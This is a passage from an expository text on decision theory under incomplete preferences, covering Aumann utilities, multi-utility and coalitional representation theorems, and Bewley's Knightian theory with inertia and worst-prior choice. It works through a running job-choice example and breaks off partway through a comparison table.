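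An agent can satisfy Aumann's axioms and have no Aumann utility. Suppose the goods are apples, bread and an infinite list of spices, and the agent compares lotteries over finite bundles only by the expected quantity of each good. It prefers more apples to fewer. For every positive whole number n, it would also give up an apple for 1/n of a loaf plus any positive amount of the nth spice. Its only other preferences are those that follow from these by independence and transitivity.

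An Aumann utility would have to give an apple a positive value a and a loaf some value b. The agent makes the trade for any amount of spice, so b/n would have to be at least a for every n, which is impossible because a is positive.

The agent nevertheless satisfies weak continuity. It never prefers to have less bread or less spice, so the axiom could fail only when z is y with extra apples. But x, y and z contain only finitely many spices, so these are all among the first N for some N. The agent then needs at least 1/N of a loaf to make up for each missing apple, and a small enough chance of x doesn't provide that much bread.

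Mixture continuity would exclude this agent, because it would require the agent to give up an apple for 1/n of a loaf without any spice, for every n, and therefore, in the limit, to give up an apple for nothing. McCarthy and colleagues prove that mixture continuity guarantees an Aumann utility when the dimension is countable. Aumann showed that weak continuity is not enough when the dimension is uncountable, and McCarthy and colleagues show that mixture continuity is not enough either. An agent can lack an Aumann utility even when some set of linear utility functions represents its preferences exactly.

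### The corrections

The existence result is Theorem A of Aumann's paper. In a 1964 correction, Aumann announced that Theorem B was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the values at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 do for the job agent, or if either of two stronger continuity assumptions replaces the weak one. Theorem C needed a corresponding change.

In 2019 Aumann published another corrigendum, which the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page describes as correcting "a minor error".

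### What the utility function is good for

An option with the highest value of u on a menu is maximal, meaning that the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it, because any option the agent strictly preferred would have a higher value. Evren, following a remark of Aumann's, sees this as the main merit of the representation and notes that it depends only on the condition for strict preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore pick a number for w and maximize u without first working out which pairs of options it can rank.

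Over a series of exchanges, an agent that sticks to one Aumann utility and never accepts an exchange that lowers that utility can't end up with something it disprefers to what it started with. At w = 0.5, for example, it would refuse to exchange the better-paid law job for T, so it could not then exchange T for the lower-paid law job.

The price is that u also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. These are the values that three of the job agent's Aumann utilities give to four jobs:

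| Job | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| L with half a point more pay | 3.8 | 4.25 | 4.7 |
| T | 4.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| M, the plain (3.5, 3.5) job | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The agent has only one strict preference among these jobs, for the better-paid law job over L. All three functions respect that preference, but they rank L and T differently. The agent's preferences don't favour one function over another, so if the agent adopts w = 0.6 and takes the law job, the choice reflects the weight it happened to adopt. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by contrast, any two functions that represent the same preferences rank all lotteries alike.

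Maximizing an Aumann utility can also rule out options that the agent could reasonably choose. On a menu of L, T and M, all three are maximal, because there is a preference gap between each pair. But L is worth 2 + 4w and T is worth 6 − 4w, so at least one of them is always worth 4 or more, and M never maximizes an Aumann utility, although an agent that takes M hasn't passed up anything it prefers.

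The agent prefers a coin toss between L and T, which is worth 4 at every weight, to M. This is a good reason not to take M if the agent can toss a coin and act on the result, because the menu then includes the toss and M is no longer maximal. Evren proves that for a certain class of preferences, when the menu includes every mixture of its options, the maximal lotteries are exactly those that maximize some Aumann utility in a suitable set. If the employers won't accept a coin toss, M remains maximal, and the agent's preference for the toss is no reason to reject it.

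The fewer preferences an agent has, the less we can learn about it from u. If the agent had a gap between every two distinct lotteries, Aumann's conditions would require nothing, and every linear function would be an Aumann utility, including one that gives every lottery the same value. We also can't tell from a single function which of its rankings are the agent's own, but two functions that rank a pair in opposite orders prove that the agent has a gap there. If one gives x the higher value, the agent neither prefers y nor is indifferent, and if the other gives y the higher value, the agent doesn't prefer x. The columns for w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 show the gap between L and T in this way. All three columns put T above M, though, so we would have to try another weight, such as 0.65, where T is worth 3.4, to find the gap between them.

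## Sets of utility functions that must all agree

No single utility function shows where an agent's preference gaps are, but a set of functions can. The job agent's value functions at the weights from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, together record all of its preferences, including the gaps. They form a multi-utility representation, which is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

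p ≿ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. If even one function in the set gives q a higher expected value than p, the agent does not weakly prefer p to q.

We defined the job agent by its weights, so it automatically has a representation of this kind. It is harder to start from an agent's preferences and find the functions.

### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

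Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem for lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two members, and it is compact if every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member. Any finite set of prizes is compact, and so is the set of sums of money from €0 to €100. The set of all sums of money is not, because the sequence €1, €2, €3 and so on has no convergent subsequence.

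The distance between prizes determines which lotteries are close to each other. Lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p if, for every continuous function of the prizes, its expected value under pₙ converges to its expected value under p. A certainty of €99.99 is therefore close to a certainty of €100. The theorem makes three assumptions about the agent's preferences over these lotteries:

1. They form a preorder.
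2. They satisfy independence.
3. They are continuous: if pₙ converges to p, qₙ converges to q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, then p ≿ q.

Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if they have a multi-utility representation whose functions are all continuous. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Preferences with this kind of continuity are also said to have a closed graph, because the set of ranked pairs contains all its limits. This implies mixture continuity, which only concerns limits reached by changing a mixing probability. The cautious agent from the previous section, which needs a strict advantage at every weight, violates mixture continuity, so its preferences don't have a closed graph.

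The set U can be very large. Suppose an agent weakly prefers one money lottery to another only if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every sum. U can then include every continuous function that never falls as the sum rises, so the agent ranks two lotteries only when everyone who likes money would agree, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Why the functions exist

As in Aumann's theorem, the proof works with the cone of improvements, which here contains the directions λ(p − q) for every λ > 0 and every pair with p ≿ q. A closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, so for any direction d outside the cone, some linear function is at least 0 on the whole cone and negative at d. In the space of lotteries, such a function is the expected value of some continuous utility function u. Expected utility under u is therefore at least as high for p as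 for q whenever p ≿ q, and moving in direction d lowers it. The set U consists of one such u for every direction outside the cone.

The job agent's cone is a wedge, and the direction from the law job L to T, (−4, 4), is outside it. The function with w = 0.7 gives this direction a value of −1.6, and the function with w = 0.3 gives the opposite direction the same value. Since the wedge is the intersection of two half-planes, at least one of these two functions also excludes each of the other directions outside it. Aumann needed a single line with every strict improvement strictly on one side. Here a line may run along the edge of the cone, because other lines can exclude the directions outside the cone that it doesn't.

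The argument assumes that the cone is closed, and most of the effort goes into proving this. Leonetti (2022) notes in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that later proofs of this kind use the same strategy and have the same difficulty. Suppose that the directions λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) converge to d. If λₙ grew without limit, pₙ and qₙ could converge to the same lottery r, and continuity would then imply only that r ≿ r.

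Independence solves this problem. For example, if one lottery gives L with probability 0.1 and the plain job M otherwise, and another gives T with probability 0.1 and M otherwise, we can cancel the shared 90% chance of M and compare L with T directly. We can therefore assume that pₙ and qₙ have no probability in common. The multiplier λₙ then measures the size of the direction, so it stays bounded along a convergent sequence of directions. Because the prize space is compact, we can pick a subsequence along which pₙ, qₙ and λₙ converge to some p, q and λ. Continuity gives p ≿ q, so d = λ(p − q) is in the cone. The Krein–Šmulian theorem from functional analysis extends this from limits of sequences to all limits.

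### Different sets for the same preferences

Dubra and colleagues also showed how far the preferences determine U. Let ⟨U⟩ contain every function we can build from U by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. If every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q, then so does every function in ⟨U⟩, so adding these functions to U doesn't change the preferences it represents. If U contains only one function u, then ⟨U⟩ contains only the constants and copies of u with a different zero point or unit, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result.

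Each of the job agent's functions between w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 is a weighted average of the functions at those two endpoints. For example, the function at w = 0.5 is their simple average. So the two-function set {0.3, 0.7} represents the same preferences as the full range from 0.3 to 0.7. A household of two people with weights 0.3 and 0.7, which ranks jobs only when both of them agree, has exactly the job agent's preferences. An agent with the set {0.3, 0.6} has different preferences. It would prefer to give up a point of pay for two points of meaning, whereas the job agent has no preference about this exchange because it is worth −0.1 at w = 0.7.

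We therefore can't tell from preferences alone whether the intermediate weights are reasonable ways of ranking jobs in their own right. This matters for any theory in which each function has a separate role. Suppose the menu contains L, T and a plain job that scores 4.2. The plain job is best at w = 0.5, where L and T are both worth 4, but not at w = 0.3 or w = 0.7. A rule that permits exactly the options that are best according to some function in the set would permit the plain job for the agent with the full range and forbid it for the household, although their preferences are the same.

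### Strict preference and ties

The four possible relations between p and q follow from the definition:

| Expected values across the functions in U | Relation |
|---|---|
| every function gives p and q the same value | indifference |
| no function favours q, and at least one favours p | p ≻ q |
| no function favours p, and at least one favours q | q ≻ p |
| some function favours p and another favours q | preference gap |

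*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the last case reserving judgment, in a model where a social planner and the members of a group each have their own set of utility functions.

A strict preference requires only one function in U to rank the preferred option strictly higher, so others can rank the two options equally. The job agent strictly prefers the plain (4.8, 4.8) job to T, but its function with w = 0.3 ranks them equally. If the agent maximized that function alone, it could choose T from a menu that contained the plain job.

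Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that we can avoid such ties in the setting of Dubra and colleagues by choosing a set that contains only Aumann utilities. One way to show this starts with constructing a single Aumann utility v. On a compact metric space, countably many functions from U can represent the preferences. We can rescale them to lie between −1 and 1 and add them with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to get v. If p ≻ q, every function in the sum gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, and at least one gives p a higher expected utility, so v does too.

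We then replace each u in U with the mixtures (1 − ε)u + εv, for every ε strictly between 0 and 1. Each mixture is an Aumann utility because it gives v positive weight. If all the mixtures give p at least as high a value as q, then letting ε shrink towards 0 shows that u does too. The new set of functions therefore represents the same preferences.

For the job agent, v can be the function with w = 0.5, and the new set contains the functions with weights strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. The set has to be infinite because any finite set of the agent's Aumann utilities has a lowest weight above 0.3, so all its functions would rank some exchanges as improvements that the function with w = 0.3 ranks as worse. We can therefore represent the job agent with two functions, or with functions that never tie on a strict preference, but not with two functions of that kind.

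Preferences can satisfy a condition, such as strictness, that some of the utility functions don't. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, meets a similar problem in a setting where the prizes are effects, the operators that physicists use to describe the possible results of a quantum measurement. Duarte gets the utility functions from a multi-utility theorem and wants to factor each one into a probability distribution over states of the world and a quantum state. A condition on the preferences isn't enough for this, because when preferences are incomplete it is weaker than the same condition on every function. Duarte therefore imposes a stronger condition on the representation itself.

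### Cautious choice

A set of utility functions can also generate a complete ranking. Under each function, a lottery has a certainty equivalent, which is the sure prize that the function rates as good as the lottery. In the cautious expected utility model, which *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) discusses, the agent values a lottery by the lowest of these certainty equivalents. The paper studies complete preferences that extend an incomplete one with a multi-utility representation. One interpretation is that the incomplete preference contains the comparisons that the agent is confident about.

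Each of the job agent's utility functions assigns a plain job a utility equal to its score, so plain jobs can serve as the sure prizes. The lowest certainty equivalent is 3.2 for both L (at w = 0.3) and T (at w = 0.7), 3.5 for M, and 4 for a coin toss between L and T. A cautious agent would therefore prefer the toss to M, and M to either L or T.

This ranking fills the gaps in the job agent's preferences without reversing any strict preference, but it violates independence, so it isn't an expected utility ranking. The cautious agent is indifferent between L and T, so by independence it should also be indifferent between L and the coin toss, but it prefers the coin toss by a wide margin.

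### When mixture continuity is enough

The closed-graph condition is stronger than the mixture continuity that Aumann considered. McCarthy and colleagues investigated whether mixture continuity is enough for a multi-utility representation in mixture spaces, which include sets of lotteries and all other convex sets. Every preference with a multi-utility representation satisfies mixture continuity, because expected values change continuously with the mixing probability. Whether the converse holds depends on the dimension of the space. The set of lotteries over n prizes has dimension n − 1. If there are countably infinitely many prizes and each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many, the dimension is countable. In every space of countable dimension, a preorder that satisfies independence and mixture continuity has a multi-utility representation made up entirely of Aumann utilities.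 In every space of uncountable dimension, some preorder satisfies both axioms but has no multi-utility representation.

Their counterexample adapts a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee. Suppose there are apples and uncountably many spices. For any set of n spices, the agent prefers gaining one apple and 1/n² of a unit of each of those spices to gaining nothing. Its only other preferences follow from these by independence and transitivity, so it has no preference between gaining an apple alone and gaining nothing.

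Suppose that some utility function respects these preferences but gives an apple a negative value, say −1. Since an apple with a full unit of any one spice is an improvement, every spice must be worth at least 1 per unit. There are uncountably many spices, so for some whole number k, uncountably many of them are worth at most k per unit. If we take n of these, a bundle with 1/n² units of each is worth at most k/n, which is less than 1 when n is larger than k. The apple and the bundle together then have negative value, although the agent prefers having both to having neither. So every function that respects the preferences gives an apple a value of at least 0. If a set of such functions represented the agent's preferences, the agent would weakly prefer an extra apple, which it doesn't.

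The argument fails if we can list the spices, because we can then make the nth spice on the list worth 2n. Any n different spices are together worth at least n(n + 1), so 1/n² of each is worth more than 1 in total.

This counterexample answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open, by showing that mixture continuity cannot replace the closed-graph condition in their theorem. It applies there because lotteries over an infinite compact space of prizes, such as the sums from €0 to €100, can spread their probability over infinitely many prizes, and the set of these lotteries has uncountable dimension.

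McCarthy and colleagues repair the result with an axiom they call countable domination. One ranked pair dominates another if the second improvement is at most finitely many times as large as the first. Formally, for x ≿ y and s ≿ t, the pair (x, y) dominates (s, t) if

xαt ≿ yαs for some α strictly between 0 and 1.

Countable domination requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that every ranked pair is dominated by one on the list. For the job agent, one pair is enough, because every other improvement is worse than some multiple of the improvement (1, 1). The agent with uncountably many spices violates the axiom, because any countable list of its improvements leaves out some spice, and no multiple of a listed improvement is weakly preferred to an improvement that contains that spice.

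Countable domination, together with mixture continuity and independence, guarantees a representation in any dimension. It is much weaker than the Archimedean axiom, but it isn't necessary for a representation. An agent that compares infinite sequences of numbers term by term has a representation with one function for each term. This agent violates countable domination because, given any countable list of sequences, we can construct one whose nth term is larger than the nth term of the nth sequence on the list.

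Even when a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, it may be impossible to choose the functions so that each gives a strictly preferred lottery a strictly higher expected utility. Suppose an agent ranks uncountably many prizes in an order where every nonempty set of prizes has a best member, so each prize except a last one has a next-best prize. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of that prize or a better one. These preferences can be represented with one function per prize. An Aumann utility, which must respect every strict preference, would have to assign each prize a higher value than the next-best prize. The gaps between these values would form uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, each containing a different rational number, but there are only countably many rational numbers.

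McCarthy and colleagues also considered stronger continuity conditions, using the weakest topology that makes all the candidate utility functions continuous. A representation requires that, for every x, the set of options weakly preferred to x and the set of options to which x is weakly preferred are both closed. This is not sufficient. The preference relation must also have a closed graph, and they left open whether that is sufficient.

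Dubra and colleagues had asked whether their theorem carries over to simple lotteries, which give only finitely many prizes, when no distance is defined between prizes. Leonetti showed that it does if the set of prizes is countable, and that it fails for every uncountable set, even if the preferences are continuous for convergent sequences. Sequences don't reach every limit in spaces like these, so Leonetti asks whether continuity for limits of every kind would be enough, which is the closed-graph question for simple lotteries. No answer seems to have appeared.

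These negative results don't contradict the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, because the two settings have different notions of convergence. Without a distance between prizes, a sequence of certain prizes of €99.9, €99.99 and so on doesn't converge to €100, so continuity doesn't apply to it. The compact metric setting has more convergent sequences, so continuity requires more of the agent. This stronger requirement is plausible for sums of money, but less so for careers, where we may have no natural measure of distance.

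### Preferences over sure options

Many incomplete preferences concern options without any risk. The independence axiom then doesn't apply, and the functions in a representation only need to agree about the order of the options. McCarthy and colleagues credit Ok with introducing multi-utility representations of preorders in 2002.

If we allow any functions, every preorder has such a representation. For each option z, let u_z give 1 to the options that the agent weakly prefers to z and 0 to the rest. If x ≿ y, transitivity implies that x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so no function gives y a higher value than x. If x is not weakly preferred to y, then u_y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. The interesting results therefore concern representations with additional properties. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits Özgür Evren and Efe Ok with the first systematic study, which gave conditions for a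 representation by continuous functions. On some topological spaces, a preorder can have a closed graph and still lack a continuous representation.

One can also ask how few functions are enough. For T, L and the better-paid law job, two functions will do: one ranks the jobs in the order better-paid law job, L, T, and the other puts T first and leaves the law jobs in the same order. Some preferences need many more. Suppose there are n old jobs and n new ones, and each new job is better than every old job except its own predecessor, with which it is in a gap. Let a₁ and a₂ be two of the old jobs, with successors b₁ and b₂. For each pair, some function has to favour the old job. But no function can do this for both pairs, because it would have to satisfy

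u(a₁) > u(b₁) ≥ u(a₂) > u(b₂) ≥ u(a₁),

which is a contradiction. So n pairs need at least n functions. For finite partial orders, the smallest number of functions is what mathematicians call the dimension of the order.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, builds a cone for preferences of this kind without using lotteries. Each element of the construction is a list of swaps between options, such as two swaps of M for L and one of L for T. The lists of favourable swaps form the cone, and a utility function assigns values to swaps without giving any favourable one a negative value. If there are finitely many options, the cone is closed, and the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every utility function ranks x at least as high as y. The construction adds no information about how strong the preferences are, since every function that respects the order of the options qualifies.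 In the theory for lotteries, comparisons between risky options rule out many of these functions.

### Coalitions of utility functions

A multi-utility representation also requires transitive preferences, because if every function in a set favours p over q and q over r, then every function favours p over r. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) generalizes the representation to any reflexive preference that satisfies independence. It replaces the set of functions with a family of sets, called coalitions. The agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if every coalition contains at least one function u with E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u).

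Suppose an agent scores jobs on pay, meaning and location and compares them by majority rule, weakly preferring one job to another if it is at least as good on at least two of the three criteria. The coalitions are the three pairs of criteria, because the agent does not weakly prefer a job that scores lower on both criteria in any pair. With the jobs A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3), A beats B on pay and location, B beats C on pay and meaning, and C beats A on meaning and location. The preferences are complete and satisfy independence, but they form a cycle.

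In an earlier version of the paper, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) add the other axioms of expected utility one at a time. When the prizes form a compact metric space, each addition restricts the family of coalitions:

| Axioms added to independence | Family of coalitions |
|---|---|
| continuity | every coalition is compact |
| continuity and transitivity | every coalition has one member |
| continuity and completeness | any two coalitions share a member |
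| continuity, completeness and no cycles of strict preference | all coalitions share a common member |
| continuity, completeness and transitive strict preference | there is a single coalition |

If every coalition has only one member, the representation reduces to the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, because each function can then block a preference by itself. If any two coalitions share a member, the preference is complete. When one coalition blocks a weak preference for p over q, all its members favour q. Every other coalition shares a member with it and therefore contains a function that favours q, so the agent weakly prefers q to p.

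If all of the job agent's functions are in a single coalition, the agent weakly prefers one job to another when *some* weight from 0.3 to 0.7 rates it at least as high. Its preferences are complete, but its indifference isn't transitive, because it is indifferent between T and each of the two law jobs but strictly prefers the better-paid law job to the other. The cautious agent that needs an advantage at every weight uses the same functions and has the same strict preferences, but it has gaps where this agent is indifferent.

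Coalitions can also represent agents that violate continuity. The agent that ranks jobs by pay and uses meaning only to break ties has no Aumann utility, but two coalitions represent its preferences. One contains only pay. The other contains the functions k × pay + meaning for every positive whole number k. If a job pays more, the extra pay outweighs any loss of meaning for some large enough k, so neither coalition blocks it. If two jobs pay the same, every function in the larger coalition ranks the one with more meaning higher. The larger coalition isn't compact because k has no upper limit, and continuity would rule this out.

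Hara and colleagues left open what transitivity adds when continuity fails. *Representations of cones and applications to decision theory* (Leonetti and Principi, 2022) answers the question with a condition on which changes coalitions can block. If every function that opposes a change z also opposes x or y, and no coalition blocks either x or y, then no coalition may block z. Majority rule violates this condition. No pair of criteria blocks the move from C to B or the move from B to A, but meaning and location together block the move from C to A. The condition nearly restates transitivity in terms of coalitions, so it is less informative than the simple forms available under continuity.

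The 2015 version uses these forms to show which results of expected utility theory still hold without transitivity. Suppose an agent satisfies every other axiom and has no cycles of strict preference. All its coalitions then share a function u, so any option that maximizes u is weakly preferred to everything else, because no coalition can block it. Therefore, some sure prize is best among all lotteries over a finite set of prizes. A finite game between two such agents also has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which we can find using only the function that each agent's coalitions share. Results about risk hold less generally. A risk-averse agent of this kind likes to diversify between two assets but may not like to diversify among three or more, even if its strict preferences are transitive.

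## Bewley's theory: gaps that come from uncertain beliefs

The job agent knows exactly what each job offers. The gaps in its preferences come from its tastes, because it has no fixed rate of exchange between pay and meaning. An agent that cares only about money can also have gaps if it doesn't know how likely the possible outcomes are. Bewley (2002) proposed a theory of such agents in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which had circulated as a working paper since 1986. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't.

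In Savage's theory, a single probability distribution represents an agent's beliefs. Bewley thought that if this were true, people would bet more than they do. If two people have the same aims and information but their probabilities make different decisions uniquely best, those probabilities must differ, so the two should be willing to bet with each other. But people often disagree about joint decisions, and they seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. Bewley suggested that many people have no definite probabilities and refuse any bet that isn't clearly favourable.

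### States, acts and priors

A state of the world specifies everything the agent is uncertain about. For a coin toss, the states are heads and tails. An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state, and a prior is a probability distribution over the states. Bewley followed Anscombe and Aumann in using lotteries with known probabilities as outcomes, so we can mix two acts by mixing their outcomes in each state.

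His agent has one utility function u and a set Π of priors. It prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under every prior:

f ≻ g if and only if E_π[u(f)] > E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π.

Suppose a ticket pays 10 if a bent coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The agent's utility is linear in money, and its priors give heads every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so the ticket's expected value ranges from 4 to 6. The agent prefers the ticket to a sure 3 and prefers a sure 7 to the ticket. It has a gap between the ticket and a sure 5, because the ticket's expected value is below 5 under some priors and above 5 under others. The gap remains after a mild sweetening of the sure amount to 5.50, which also lies between 4 and 6.

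If the agent knew the coin was fair, it would be indifferent between the ticket and 5. Its preferences therefore have gaps only when it doesn't know the probabilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still applies when it does.

The mathematics is the same as for the job agent. The job's pay corresponds to the payoff on heads, its meaning to the payoff on tails, and the weight on pay to the chance of heads, so the law job becomes an act that yields 6 on heads and 2 on tails. The interpretation is different, though. The coin agent could narrow its range of priors by tossing the bent coin a thousand times, but the job agent could not learn from any such experiment how much pay a point of meaning is worth.

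### The axioms

Bewley's axioms are about strict preference. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, gave a version for weak preference that is easier to compare with the earlier theorems. It has six axioms:

1. The preferences form a preorder.
2. They satisfy independence.
3. They satisfy mixture continuity (under the name "Archimedean continuity").
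4. They are monotonic: if the agent weakly prefers f's outcome to g's in every state, it weakly prefers f to g.
5. They are complete for constant acts, which give the same lottery in every state.
6. The agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set of priors such that f ≿ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every prior in the set.

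Axiom 5 makes the agent's tastes complete. Together with independence and continuity, it gives a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for constant acts. We can then represent each act as a list of utilities, one for each state. The directions of improvement between these lists form a closed convex cone, as they do for lotteries. The cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each given by one coefficient per state. By monotonicity, a higher utility in one state never makes an act worse, so no coefficient can be negative. We can therefore rescale each half-space's coefficients to add up to 1, which turns them into a prior.

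The strict and weak versions differ at the edge of the range. The agent in Gilboa and colleagues' version prefers the ticket to a sure 4, because the ticket is worth 4 at the lowest prior and more at every other. Bewley's agent has a gap between the two, like the cautious job agent that needs an advantage at every weight. Bewley also assumes that more utility in any state makes an act strictly better, so each of his priors gives every state a positive probability.

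Bewley credited the representation to earlier work by Aumann and the statisticians Cedric Smith and Peter Walley. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, also cite a similar result that Giron and Rios published in 1980.

### How far preferences determine the priors

Gilboa and colleagues prove that only one closed and convex set of priors represents given preferences. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. Uniqueness of the set requires convexity because the priors 0.4 and 0.6 alone give the same preferences as the whole range between them, just as the job agent's two endpoint weights do.

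With two states, the lowest and highest probability of heads determine the preferences completely. Bewley points out that with more states such bounds may not be enough. Suppose that candidates A and B each have a chance between 0.2 and 0.4 of winning an election, and a third candidate wins otherwise. One agent is sure that A and B are equally likely to win, while another allows every combination of chances in that range. Both agents have the same lowest and highest probabilities for every event. But the first agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays if A wins and one that pays the same if B wins, while the second cannot compare them.

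Alon and Lehrer studied an agent that only judges whether one event is at least as likely as another. Its judgments can also follow a unanimity rule over a set of priors, but they reveal less about that set. For the bent coin, the ranges 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.6 give the same judgments. In both cases the agent cannot say which side is more likely, but it thinks each side is more likely than an impossible event and less likely than a certain one. Alon and Lehrer therefore refer to the largest set of priors that fits the judgments. Bewley's agent reveals more because it can compare the ticket with lotteries of known probability. If it prefers the ticket to a 35% chance of 10 but not to a 45% chance, its lowest probability of heads is between 35% and 45%.

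### The inertia assumption

Preferences alone don't determine whether the agent chooses the ticket or 5. Bewley added an inertia assumption, under which the agent keeps its status quo unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that starts with 5 keeps the money, and the same agent would keep the ticket if it had started with that. It buys a ticket only for less than 4 and sells one only for more than 6.

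Bewley's theory explains why people with different opinions may not bet. If one agent's range for heads is 0.4 to 0.6 and another's is 0.5 to 0.7, there is no price at which both want to trade. For both to want to trade, one agent's lowest probability must exceed the other's highest. If the second agent's range were 0.65 to 0.8, for example, it would buy a ticket that pays 10 on heads at any price between 6 and 6.50, and the first agent would sell.

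Bewley suggested that inertia might also explain why some insurance markets don't exist and why wages are rigid. He came to the theory after failing to explain wages with existing concepts. If a firm's prospects are hard to assess, its owners and workers may be unable to agree on a fair wage. Because haggling is costly, they may prefer to update the old wage by a simple formula. He described these applications as speculation.

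Inertia also prevents series of exchanges that leave the agent worse off, such as trading the better-paid law job for T and then T for the original law job. An agent with inertia won't swap 5.50 for the ticket, so it can't then swap the ticket for 5. If every exchange it accepts is an improvement, then by transitivity it prefers what it ends up with to what it had at the start.

### Is inertia rational?

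The axioms do not imply inertia. Bewley conceded that "inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and agreed that it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable to the status quo. An agent could also avoid the losing exchanges by settling on the prior 0.5 and always maximizing expected value, just as it could by adopting one Aumann utility. This agent would have the same preferences as Bewley's, but it would buy the ticket for anything under 5 and sell it for anything over 5. The gap between buying and selling prices therefore comes from incompleteness and inertia together, and an agent that trades at one price may still have incomplete preferences.

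Inertia can also make the agent miss a sure profit. Suppose someone offers it a ticket on heads for 4.50 and later a ticket on tails for 4.50. Each ticket is worth between 4 and 6 to the agent, so it doesn't prefer buying either one to refusing, and it declines both. If it had bought both, it would have paid 9 and received 10 whichever way the coin landed.

Bewley's formal defence excludes cases like this one. In the first of his three versions of the assumption, the agent applies inertia only to opportunities to which it had given probability zero. In the second, the agent anticipates new opportunities and plans for them. Bewley proves that there is then a plan that shows inertia and that no other plan beats under every prior. The proof assumes that the payoffs of different opportunities are independent, which the payoffs of the two tickets are not. He notes that without some such assumption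 there may be no such plan, and the tickets are an example. Buying neither is worse than buying both, but any plan to buy a ticket includes a purchase that isn't an improvement when the agent makes it.

The third version is for people who cannot plan for everything. They make rough plans and change them only when they see an improvement. Bewley gives an example showing that they cannot always defend this by saying that ignoring unlikely opportunities does little harm. Someone borrows against a future income of 3 or 5, and thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Insurance may later come on the market, paying 2 if income is low for every 1 it costs if income is high. If she ignores this possibility, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When the insurance appears, she declines it, because buying it would be a loss at the prior 1/6. But planning to borrow slightly more and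 buy a little insurance if it is offered would have been better under every prior, however unlikely the offer. Bewley therefore argued only that nobody can foresee every contingency, and that a wise person might well show inertia. This supports inertia as a sensible habit in many situations, but not as a requirement of rationality.

### Completing the preferences with the worst prior

Gilboa and colleagues argue that a person who has to decide can't leave every comparison open, so they instead give the agent two preference relations. The first, ≿\*, contains the preferences that the agent could convince other people are right. The second, ≿^, is complete and determines what the agent chooses. It only has to contain preferences that nobody could convince the agent are wrong. They call the first objectively rational and the second subjectively rational, though "objective" here means only that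 other people would accept the reasons.

The relation ≿\* satisfies the six axioms above and so has a set of priors that must all agree. The relation ≿^ is a complete, monotonic and continuous preorder that strictly prefers some act to another. It need only satisfy independence when the third act in the mixture is constant. Two further axioms link the relations:

- Consistency: if f ≿\* g, then f ≿^ g.
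- Caution: if f is a constant act and g ≿\* f does not hold, then f ≿^ g.

Caution means that the agent chooses a sure thing over an uncertain act unless it can justify the uncertain act to others. Together the two axioms fix the value of the ticket. For any sum up to 4, ticket ≿\* sum, so by Consistency the agent weakly prefers the ticket when it has to choose. For any sum above 4, ticket ≿\* sum fails, so by Caution the agent weakly prefers the money. By continuity, it is then indifferent between the ticket and exactly 4, the ticket's expected value at the worst prior. The same reasoning applies to every act, so

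f ≿^ g if and only if the lowest expected utility of f across the priors is at least as high as that of g.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule in 1989, with a separate axiom that requires the agent to like hedging. Gilboa and colleagues show that Caution makes that axiom unnecessary, and that if Caution requires a strict preference for the sure thing, ≿^ need only be a complete and continuous preorder.

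≿^ violates full independence. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails are both worth 4 at their worst priors, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires the agent to stay indifferent when each ticket is mixed in equal proportions with the heads ticket. But the heads ticket mixed with itself is still worth 4, while the mixture of heads and tails gives an even chance of 10 in both states and is worth 5. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the agent needn't be embarrassed by this violation, because only the mixture of heads and tails removes the uncertainty. The cautious expected utility model violates independence for a similar reason, with utility functions in place of priors.

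An agent that uses the worst prior behaves differently from Bewley's agent with inertia. These are the prices at which each would trade, if both have the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the insurance pays 10 on tails:

| Situation | Bewley's agent with inertia | Agent that uses the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
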